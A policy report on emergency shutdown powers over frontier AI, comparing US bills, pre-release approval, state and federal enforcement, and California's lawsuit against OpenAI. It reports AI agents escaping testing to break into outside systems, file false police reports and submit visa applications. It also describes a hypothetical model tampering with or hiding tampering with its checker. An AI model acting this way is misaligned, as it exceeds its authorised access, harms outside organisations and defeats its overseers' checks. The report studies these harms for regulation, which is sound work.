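A mine inspector can see a cracked roof, but an official assessing a frontier model may have only test results that experts interpret differently. An official who orders a shutdown as a first step on such evidence will sometimes be wrong, and the mistake could cost a developer billions of dollars. It therefore matters a great deal what triggers an emergency power, how much proof it requires, who decides to use it, how long it lasts, who hears an appeal and how it ends.

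### What would trigger an emergency order

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed design. Its July text would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision still relies on IVOs and still lets the government block dangerous models. The deadlines and standards of proof given here are from the July text.

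Like the state laws, that text sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The incident must involve an AI model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

The word "imminent" may be a weaker limit than it seems. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". That covers a present risk of a later disaster, so a model that could help someone build a weapon next year arguably qualifies today. A company's lawyers would reply that Congress must have meant something by "imminent", and a court might agree. Congress could avoid the argument by stating how soon the harm has to be, or by saying that timing doesn't matter if the harm would be irreversible.

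Under this wording, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack, because the bill counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. But to stop the training, the Secretary would have had to find a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly complains that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. An official could still have argued that agents able to break into one company's servers might break into a hospital's next.

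Another bipartisan bill from July would set a lower bar. It would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it considers capable of causing "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. A test based on capability alone would be easier to apply, but it could cover every leading model, including those with good safeguards.

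The FRONTIER Act makes up for its high bar by letting the Secretary restrict part of a company's work. For instance, an order could ban only training runs with internet access. An order banning a model would also cover modified versions of it, so a company could not escape the order by slightly retraining the model and renaming it. Unless the order exempted them, it would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the banned model's outputs.

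### Proof, and the person who decides

The Secretary needs more proof for a final order than for a provisional one. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination. The Secretary normally has to warn the company first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if the danger is too close to wait, as long as the Secretary gives the reasons in writing. A final order requires a written finding with the facts behind it. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must come with a technical assessment that uses them.

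The company can ask for a hearing, where the government has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define this phrase. In federal contracting rules, where it is the standard for suspending suppliers, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. If the same meaning applies here, the government's burden is fairly light.

A light burden of proof makes sense for an order that lasts a few weeks. In the invented training run described earlier, a model either stopped tampering with its checker or learned to hide the tampering. Nobody could prove that the model was dangerous, but an official could reasonably believe it was and order the company to keep it off the internet until better tests settled the question. The same evidence would be a poor basis for keeping the model off the market for a year.

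The Secretary alone decides but must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security. The Secretary may also choose the officer who conducts the hearing, so the company would present its objections to the person who issued the order or to someone that person picked. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, makes a criticism that matters here because a Secretary without a strong technical office would depend on the company and its IVO to explain the danger.

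The Secretary doesn't have to wait for an IVO's 72-hour referral, and could act on an incident report or a tip from an employee.

### How long an order lasts and how it ends

If a company waits until the last day to ask for a hearing, and each side uses all the time allowed, an order would follow this timeline.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company receives a provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
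| 3 | Deadline for sending the order to committees of Congress |
| 10 | Last day for the company to request a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary's ruling after the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

A company that asks for a hearing on the first day can shorten this. The Secretary would then have to rule by day 30, and the provisional order would lapse by day 37 unless a final order replaced it. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. A final order can be renewed any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts.

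These expiry dates are the best part of the design. Without them, an official would risk blame for lifting an order if something later went wrong, but would risk very little by leaving it in place. When an order expires by itself, anyone who wants to continue it has to make the case for doing so.

Every order also has to state the conditions for lifting it and, where a fix is possible, describe the fix. The Secretary must lift the order once the company meets those conditions or the danger has passed, and must answer a company's request to lift it within 14 days. This writes the pyramid's downward step into law. The stated conditions also give engineers a specific target, such as showing that a monitor covers every training run.

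The appeal is weaker. No court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. If a provisional order removed all of the $50 billion developer's products from the market in the earlier example, the company could lose about $6.2 billion in revenue over 45 days before a judge considered whether the order was justified. The federal district court in Washington could overturn a final order only if the order was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise.

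Fines alone would not make that company obey. It earns about $137 million a day, nearly fourteen times the maximum daily fine of $10 million for one violation. The threat of prison for wilful violations matters more, and so does a clause that makes it easier for the government to get an injunction. Once the government shows that a company has broken an order or is about to, the court must order the company to comply.

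The bill's exclusivity clause would also bar federal officials, including the President, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. The clause could stop a future administration from using export controls to bypass the hearing and the deadlines. But it depends on the reason officials give, so an administration that cited espionage instead might avoid it.

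### Four bills in Congress

Three other proposals put the decision to stop a model at a different point or in different hands.

| | Is approval needed before release? | Who tests | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No | Licensed IVOs | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review later |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The model has to meet government standards, and the Secretary can block it | Government evaluators inside the company | The Secretary of Commerce |
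| MONITOR Act | Yes | IVOs | The regulator, by withholding approval |
| Anthropic's draft | No | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

The SAFE AI Act comes from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced their outline, and a discussion draft followed within two weeks. Hashim and colleagues consider the act the strongest of the three bills from members of Congress. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release and before internal use, so the law would cover research models like those behind OpenAI's incidents if staff used them.

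The draft would also let the government's AI testing centre limit how fast a company's models improve, or how much computing power and other resources go into developing them. The centre could require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research. None of the other proposals goes this far. A limit on the rate of improvement would be hard to enforce because it would require measuring "capabilities" on a scale that both the company and a court accepted. Limits on computing power would be easier to check.

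The main problem with the SAFE AI Act is timing. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would begin 18 months later. Until then, the Secretary would lack most of the milder measures and the evaluators who could say when an emergency order is needed.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would set up a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted the law to require them everywhere (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). His bill relies on private verifiers for the testing, while the SAFE draft uses government staff. Private verifiers may be quicker to hire, but a government that does its own testing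 depends less on others' accounts of the danger.

By contrast, Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

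Under Anthropic's rule, evaluators would report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start when an IVO concludes that the risk exists. If an evaluator found the danger in the first week of a two-month assessment, Anthropic's rule would let it wait seven more weeks before reporting it.

The Commerce Department would then have to ask a judge to block the release (Neely 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*). Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic has said it will revise part of the draft bill (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

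Under American workplace law, a mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order workers out of the mine without anyone's approval. A factory inspector can only recommend action, and the Labor Department must ask a federal court for an order. A judge can act within hours in an emergency, so going to court first need not be slow if the evidence is simple. But evidence about a frontier model is usually complicated, and a judge might reasonably want to hear from the company's experts before stopping a product that millions of people use.

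A better compromise would let the Secretary act first and require a judge to confirm the order within, say, ten days. The government could then respond to an emergency immediately, and a company facing a mistaken or malicious order would not have to wait 45 days for an independent decision.

### The case for approval before release

An emergency order requires the government to notice a danger and prove it, and the model stays on the market if officials do nothing. An approval system instead bars release until the developer has shown that the model is safe enough, so gaps in the evidence count against release.

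Amodei made the best-known case for such a system in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He wants qualified outsiders to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks.

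Anthropic previously supported laws that mainly required transparency. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created useless paperwork while missing the real dangers. He thinks the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model proved that the dangers were real.

Requiring approval before release also avoids some problems with removing a model later. No hospital or bank depends on the model yet, so a refusal harms fewer people and is easier for officials to carry out. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the decision before release may be the only one that has any effect.

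The bill Anthropic circulated four months later is much weaker than Amodei's essay. Amodei proposed blocking models that fail high safety standards, while the draft would make the government prove to a judge that a disaster is imminent. Automated research, the fourth danger in the essay, is also missing from the risks Politico listed. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represents policies the company has advocated since June. Amodei did ask for protection against political favouritism, and a judge would provide some, but that does not explain the higher bar for blocking a model.

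### The case against it

Aviation is a troubling example for anyone who worries about delay, because the FAA usually takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft, while AI companies release new models every few months. David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, predicts long queues of models waiting for approval (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). The DMV is the American driver-licensing office, which is known for its long queues.

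Amodei's own essay contains evidence for this worry. He complains that medicines take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory system, partly because regulators assume that most drugs will fail, and he wants faster approval for drugs that AI helps to discover. An AI regulator would face the same temptation to be too cautious, since the public would blame it for a disaster but rarely for a useful product that arrived late. Delay can even reduce safety, because a model that finds security flaws also helps people fix them, and defenders can't use it while it awaits approval.

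Sacks also argues that strict rules would help Anthropic by burdening its competitors. Amodei replies that the rules his company supports exempt small companies and less capable models. Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite heavy regulation. That comparison isn't very reassuring, because the city could lose a hundred restaurants and still have plenty, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. The exemptions protect start-ups, but not a fifth or sixth company trying to reach the frontier. That company would face the full process before it had the incumbents' revenue or experience with the regulator.

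The July FRONTIER bill would let officials raise the computing threshold to exempt smaller developers, but never lower it. If training became more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and officials could not lower the threshold to cover it.

The strongest objection to an approval system seems to be political misuse. An official who wants to punish a company under the FRONTIER Act has to write down a reason, send it to Congress and eventually defend it in court. Under an approval system, the official can just leave the company's application undecided. This risk already exists. *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reports that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called CAISSI, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The administration also already runs what *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto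 AI* (Conner, 2026) describes as licensing in practice, under a framework it has not published.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should instead focus on resilience, meaning defences that work whichever model an attacker uses. For example, hospitals could fix their software faster, and companies that make DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences. Such defences would still help if a foreign company released a similar model or someone stole the weights. They also argue that licensing concentrates AI in a few companies and makes society more fragile.

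Blocking one model rarely removes a danger for long, because competitors will usually catch up. But hospitals can't replace their software in a week, and a few months' delay could give them time to prepare. Resilience offers less protection against a model that escapes its developer's control before anyone knows what to defend. Governments need both the power to block models and resilience, and money spent on better hospital software would be useful even if the fears about AI turned out to be exaggerated.

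Drug regulation offers a way to keep most of the benefits of approval with less delay. An American company that wants to start testing a new drug on people sends its evidence to the Food and Drug Administration and can begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. A similar rule for AI would require outside tests before release, then let the company release the model after a fixed period unless an official blocked it in writing. The government could still stop a dangerous model, but it could not hold up a release by failing to respond. The period would have to be long enough for real testing, and it should be paused if the company withheld information.

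Requiring approval before release would still have missed the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to release the models involved. An approval system also needs either rules for training and internal use, as in the SAFE draft, or an emergency power that covers both, as in the FRONTIER Act.

### Powers that nobody has used

Ayres and Braithwaite expected regulators to use the top of the pyramid rarely, but if a regulator never uses it, companies may conclude that it never will. In Australia, banks charged customers, including some who had died, for services they never provided. A public inquiry led by the former judge Kenneth Hayne reported in 2018 that the regulator responsible for the banks' conduct rarely took them to court and that the regulator responsible for their financial soundness never had, although both had strong legal powers.

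An AI regulator may also hesitate because it does not know what a shutdown order would do. Officials would need to know which data centres run the model, which hospitals or power companies depend on it, and whether copies exist outside the company's control. If they have to find this out during an emergency, they may delay or choose a weaker order than they need, and a developer that knows this has less reason to fear a shutdown order.

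Practicing shutdown orders would help. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to test their power to stop a model in front of an independent observer, and governments could test their own powers the same way. Once a year, the regulator could send each large developer a mock order to suspend one model or cut one training run off from the internet. An observer would time how long the company took to comply and check whether anything kept running. OpenAI says it can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, and a drill would measure how long it takes to issue that instruction after receiving a government order.

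The emergency section of the FRONTIER Act requires regular reports to Congress on how the Secretary uses the power, but it doesn't require drills. Adding them would cost little, and the results would be useful even if the Secretary never issued a real order. If a drill showed that a company took two days to find everyone who had to approve the shutdown, the company and the government could fix that before a real order.

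Some decisions could also be made in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall by a fixed amount, so nobody has to choose the threshold during a panic. American exchanges did this four times in March 2020. A regulator could announce that it would respond to any model breaking into an outside organisation's computers by immediately ordering the company to cut similar models off from the internet until someone had explained how the break-in happened. This order would be smaller than a full shutdown, and officials would probably have had several occasions to use it in 2026. Companies that saw the regulator issue a small order promptly would have more reason to believe that it would issue a large one.

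## When states, courts and national governments step in

Congress has not yet passed any of the emergency powers proposed in those bills. When AI agents began breaking into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026, American officials had to use their existing powers. California's attorney general sued OpenAI under consumer protection and nuisance law, and the White House asked the largest developers for promises. Neither response was designed for frontier AI, and it was unclear whether either the state or the federal government was the right one to act.

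### Reasons to move a decision up

A state has too little reason to prevent harm that falls mostly on people elsewhere. In November, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits sued five AI developers. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the agents' other targets included the University of New Mexico's digital library, the state of Georgia's vote-count data, and the Philadelphia police, who received a false report. None of these is in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

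Suppose a safeguard would cost California's developers $100 million and prevent $500 million of expected damage across the United States. California has about 12% of the country's people, so if the damage fell evenly, the safeguard would save Californians about $60 million. A legislature that cared only about its own state would reject the safeguard, although the country would gain a net $400 million.

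Hilary Sigman found in *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies* (2005) that water quality was about 4% worse downstream of American states that had taken over the enforcement of federal water pollution rules. California hasn't been similarly lax about AI so far, since it was the first state to regulate frontier developers. But it would be risky for the other states to rely on California to protect them.

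Expertise is also scarce. The EU's AI Office has about 40 people in its safety unit, and fifty American states could not each hire a team like that. Even New York's new office, which can charge developers for its costs, will compete with the companies it oversees for the same specialists.

Supporters of a single national law tend to stress conflicts between state rules. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, quotes one co-sponsor, Representative Scott Peters, who wants uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". For frontier developers, such conflicts are still mostly a future concern. The laws in California, New York and Illinois have the same main thresholds, and a company that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. A true conflict would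 arise if, for example, one state required a company to publish a document that another state required it to keep secret.

Differences between states can be useful. CSIS describes the states as test beds, and the history of mandatory audits supports this. California's legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. Illinois adopted one a year later, so other legislatures will be able to see how it works before they copy it.

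### Reasons to keep several enforcers

A second enforcer can still act if the first is captured by the industry, short of money or not interested. Suppose the federal government and a state each have a 50% chance of bringing a serious case against a developer that broke the law. If they decide independently, the chance that the developer faces at least one serious case is 75%. The figure would be lower if both relied on the same documents from the company, because they would tend to miss the same violations.

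In the United States, state and federal examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared their ratings of the same banks and found that federal examiners lowered a bank's safety rating almost twice as often. The state examiners seem to have been softer partly because they worried about the local economy. Regulators in a state whose tax revenue depends on AI companies could easily develop the same worry.

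The federal government can also be more lenient than the states. In 2004 the agency that supervises national banks exempted them from most state laws against predatory mortgages. Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar found in *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (2019) that these banks then made more of the risky loans that the state laws had restricted. Nobody in 2004 could be sure which level of government would be too lenient, and the same is true of AI now.

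It makes sense to treat testing and enforcement differently. One well-staffed national body could run the tests and write the technical standards, while several authorities kept the right to sue a company that broke those standards. The EU has instead given the Commission sole power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models. If the Commission's AI Office hesitates, no national regulator can fine the company in its place.

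### California's case against OpenAI

In August 2026, a group of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office. California then opened its own investigation. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced the investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a binding demand for evidence, on 30 September. Bonta sued on 16 November.

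The state office that receives incident reports under SB 53 cannot check them against a company's records, but the attorney general can subpoena those records and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI responded to a subpoena with "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) quotes the accusation that the company "failed to substantially comply".

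According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

OpenAI looks bad for not disclosing more than fifty incidents, but that doesn't prove it broke a law. No American law requires a company to publish every loss of control, and many of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. But they would be strong evidence that OpenAI misled people if it gave the impression that its list of incidents was complete or that it had its experiments under control.

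### Why general law carries the case

Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were strictly controlled while leaving safeguards off its experimental models and missing signs that agents had escaped. Headwaters Wire reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework.

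The complaint also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance. This old doctrine lets officials stop someone from interfering with a right the whole community shares, such as the use of a river. Bonta argues that almost any computer connected to the internet could be at risk the next time OpenAI loses control of its agents.

SB 53 was in force when the agents attacked Hugging Face, but the complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on public nuisance. A violation of SB 53 could still support the case, because breaking another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. That makes the Unfair Competition Law useful for enforcing statutes with weak penalties or none. LawAI, a legal think tank, expects California to use it to enforce AB 2013, the state's law on disclosing training data, which has no enforcement clause.

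A case that relied on SB 53 alone would have been much harder to win. Bonta would have had to show that the attack met the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, that OpenAI broke its Frontier Governance Framework rather than its Preparedness Framework, or that its statements fell outside the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state only needs to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public. A judge can then order the company to change its practices, while SB 53's main remedy is a small fine.

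California wrote SB 53 for frontier developers, but it relied on an older, general law for its first big case against one. SB 53 focuses on disasters and published documents, and the events of 2026 involved neither. General laws are vague enough to cover harms that nobody predicted, but developers can't easily tell in advance what those laws require of them.

### What the state wants and how OpenAI replied

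The state wants the court to order an end to the alleged practices and the nuisance, and to make OpenAI return any money or property it improperly obtained and give up any profits from the violations. It also wants each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, to pay $2,500 for every violation.

The size of the fine depends almost entirely on what the court counts.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for both defendants |
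|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control OpenAI admitted | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each hostile action against Hugging Face, as the complaint counts them | About 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each Californian user misled about safety (invented number) | 1 million | $5 billion |

A judge could set a lower amount per violation, and probably would if the total became absurdly large. Taking back the profits may not bring in much either, because OpenAI never sold the research models that attacked Hugging Face. The state could argue that false promises about safety helped sell ChatGPT, but it would have to estimate how many people subscribed because of them.

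The court order could therefore matter more than the money. A judge could order OpenAI to keep test agents off the internet, and could appoint an outside monitor to report on whether it complied. OpenAI has already promised some such changes, but it can abandon those promises at any time, whereas ignoring a court order would put it in contempt of court. The judge would need expert help to write an order that still made sense after another year of AI progress.

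OpenAI did not deny that it had a problem in its reply to the suit. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that California seemed to be singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI would continue to share information with the attorney general. Pusateri is right that OpenAI isn't alone, since Anthropic and Google models also broke into other organisations' systems. But that is a better reason to investigate the other companies than to drop this case. The accusation of stonewalling is harder to judge. Seven weeks is a short time to answer a large demand for documents, especially when some of them describe security flaws, but it was enough time for OpenAI to send more than blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

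California courts have disagreed about how far public nuisance law extends. Several counties and cities used it to make former lead paint manufacturers pay to clean up old homes, because the companies had promoted paint they knew was dangerous. In 2021, however, an Orange County judge rejected a nuisance claim against opioid makers. OpenAI's lawyers will probably argue that the attack is over and there is nothing left to stop. The state's best response is to point to the number of incidents, which makes the danger look continuous.

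The lead paint case also shows how slow this route can be. Santa Clara County sued in 2000, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. A judge can issue a preliminary order much sooner, but only if the state can already show that it is likely to win. Frontier models change every few months, so a final judgment that took several years would apply to models nobody still used.

The nonprofits' lawsuit also uses the Unfair Competition Law, but it is against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, so their case may fail before a court considers whether the companies were careless. Still, their suit provides a backup, because it could continue if Bonta accepted a weak settlement.

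### When federal law displaces state law

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same matter. It would resolve conflicts between rules, but it could also remove the states as a backup. The Trump administration has wanted it since 2025. That year the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in December the president issued an executive order instead. According to CSIS, the order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined ways to withhold federal money from states with "onerous" ones.

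ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway. The privacy group EPIC has fought each federal attempt at preemption since the order and argues that no president or agency can erase a state's AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about a president acting alone, since an executive order is not a statute. It is less clearly right about agencies, because the banking agency displaced state laws in 2004. But that agency was using powers Congress had given it over national banks, and no comparable statute exists for frontier AI.

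Congress could pass one, and the FRONTIER Act began as an attempt to do so. Its sponsors have retreated on preemption twice.

| Version (2026) | Effect on state law |
|---|---|
| June discussion draft | For three years, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" |
| July bill | States could not create new duties for developers on transparency, auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks |
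| Trahan's December revision | Stronger state laws survive |

The June wording comes from Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Lori Trahan's office says that after the campaign group Public Knowledge and others objected, she and Obernolte narrowed the ban in July to leave child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing to the states. Public Knowledge then backed the bill.

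The July bill would stop states from adding their own audit or reporting duties, even if federal officials never enforced the federal ones. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, describes the bill as creating a national "floor" for developers, which is misleading because a floor would let states demand more. The December revision comes much closer to a real floor. Hashim and colleagues report that neither of the two rival bills overrides stronger state laws, and call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The shift may not last, because any bill still needs the president's signature and the White House asked Congress for preemption as recently as March. Supporters of a federal law may have to accept some limits on state laws in return.

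California's case against OpenAI would probably have survived even under the July bill, which let states enforce general laws that do not target AI developers. But OpenAI could have argued that a court order specifying how it must monitor its agents in effect imposed a new duty on developers. If Congress wants to protect such cases, it should do so explicitly in any federal law.

### Sharing enforcement

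The bill's sponsors also wanted states to help enforce the federal rules. They explained in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that state attorneys general could opt in to receive companies' reports and take action themselves. The July bill would let those who opted in seek up to $1 million per violation per day when developers breach their duties (Lori Trahan's office, 2026).

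This would give a state better tools than it has now. For a breach lasting thirty days, California could seek $30 million instead of the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation. A small state without its own AI law could also sue, using the findings of auditors it did not have to hire.

Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the June draft, though, would have let the federal government freeze and override any state lawsuit at any time by filing its own. This would avoid contradictory orders from two courts, but it is a serious flaw because a federal official who wanted to protect a company could file a weak case, freeze the state's strong one and then settle cheaply. In the earlier example, if the federal government blocks the state whenever it has no serious case of its own, the chance of a serious case falls from 75% to 50%,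 the same as if the federal government were the only enforcer.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act has a milder rule. States can't start a new case under it against a company while a federal one is pending, but a federal case does not automatically end a state case already under way. An AI law could go further and let the federal case take priority only if it covered the same violations and sought remedies at least as strong. The state's case could restart if the federal one had made no progress after, say, six months.

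### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House has acted ahead of Congress. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the president covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. President Trump has called it "morally binding", but no court would enforce it.

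The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, now manages the accord. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology. Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", but no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is in charge of building a system for developers to warn the government about hacks and other failures.

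On 3 December the Force and the six companies agreed on the dates that Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

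The companies set no date for the audits to finish, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31 for an audit that takes years. Each company also hires its own auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. The deadline may change little for OpenAI and Anthropic, because both already had agreements with outside evaluators by mid-November.

A president can set up a committee of his own officials without asking Congress, but the committee gets no new power over private companies. The Supreme Court set that limit in 1952, when it stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills without a law that allowed it. The Force can therefore coordinate what its members' agencies may already do, but beyond that it has to rely on persuasion.

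### Approval without a licensing law

The administration also seems to decide in practice when some models can be released. Hashim and colleagues, like Conner, treat this as de facto licensing, and they write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise it.

This has little formal basis. CSIS recounts that Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House in April, and that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, then talked about an order that would allow powerful models to be released only "after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June was only voluntary. The Commerce Department's testing centre has signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, in addition to its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

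| What the government wants | Legal basis | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| An external auditor by 31 December | The accord, a voluntary pledge | No legal penalty |
| Prompt reports of incidents to the Force | The Force's own request | A warning, with no stated penalty |
| Access to a model before release | The June order and testing agreements, both voluntary | No stated penalty |
| Approval before release | No licensing statute, and no published rule | Unclear; officials could turn to other powers |
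| Compliance with an export control order | Export control law | Fines, and prison for wilful violations |

Even without a licensing law, a company might hesitate to refuse a request higher in the table, because officials could respond with the kind of order in the last row. The government had already used such an order in June, for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even inside the United States, so such an order can stop some of a company's own staff from working on a model, as well as customers abroad from using it.

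### Speed and its price

The White House can act faster than a state can through the courts. California filed a complaint almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and a final judgment may take years. The White House can call six chief executives to a meeting and have them agree to deadlines less than a month away. Its officials can also use intelligence about foreign hackers that a state attorney general or a judge may never see. These are large advantages in an emergency, and the government should not give them up.

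If officials have not published a standard, a company that thinks they treated it unfairly can't show that they broke it. The main export control statute also exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary law that lets courts review federal agencies, although a company could still argue that an order was unconstitutional or went beyond the statute. If officials approved a dangerous model because they liked the company's owner, the public would have no written decision to criticise.

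Executive policy is also easy to reverse. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents some control over industry, to order developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The next president could close the Super Intelligence Force just as quickly, as could Trump himself if he lost interest. By contrast, repealing SB 53 would take a vote of California's legislature.

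Easy reversal is sometimes useful because officials can drop a bad rule without waiting for Congress. That makes the arrangement a reasonable stopgap while Congress debates the three bills, as long as developers and the public can see how it works. The administration could publish its tests, set a time limit for each review and give written reasons when it objects to a release. These steps wouldn't require a new law, and they would delay an urgent order by a few hours at most.

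The accord may prove easier to enforce than one would expect from Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which calls it "nonbinding." If a company falsely announced in January that it had hired an auditor, a state attorney general could sue it for deceiving the public, much as California is suing OpenAI. A company that openly refused to hire one would be safer from such a suit, because it would have broken a promise without lying about it.

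## When a national government does not enforce

An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal in June 2026, but Australia has no say in how OpenAI tests its agents in California. It can regulate what foreign developers sell in Australia, as the EU does in its own market, but that gives it little control over models they never sell. For those models, Australia depends on American authorities, and the federal government has so far relied mostly on promises. A country that wants more protection has to press the developer's government. To do so fairly, it needs to know whether that government is overseeing its developers properly.

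### Certifying countries instead of companies

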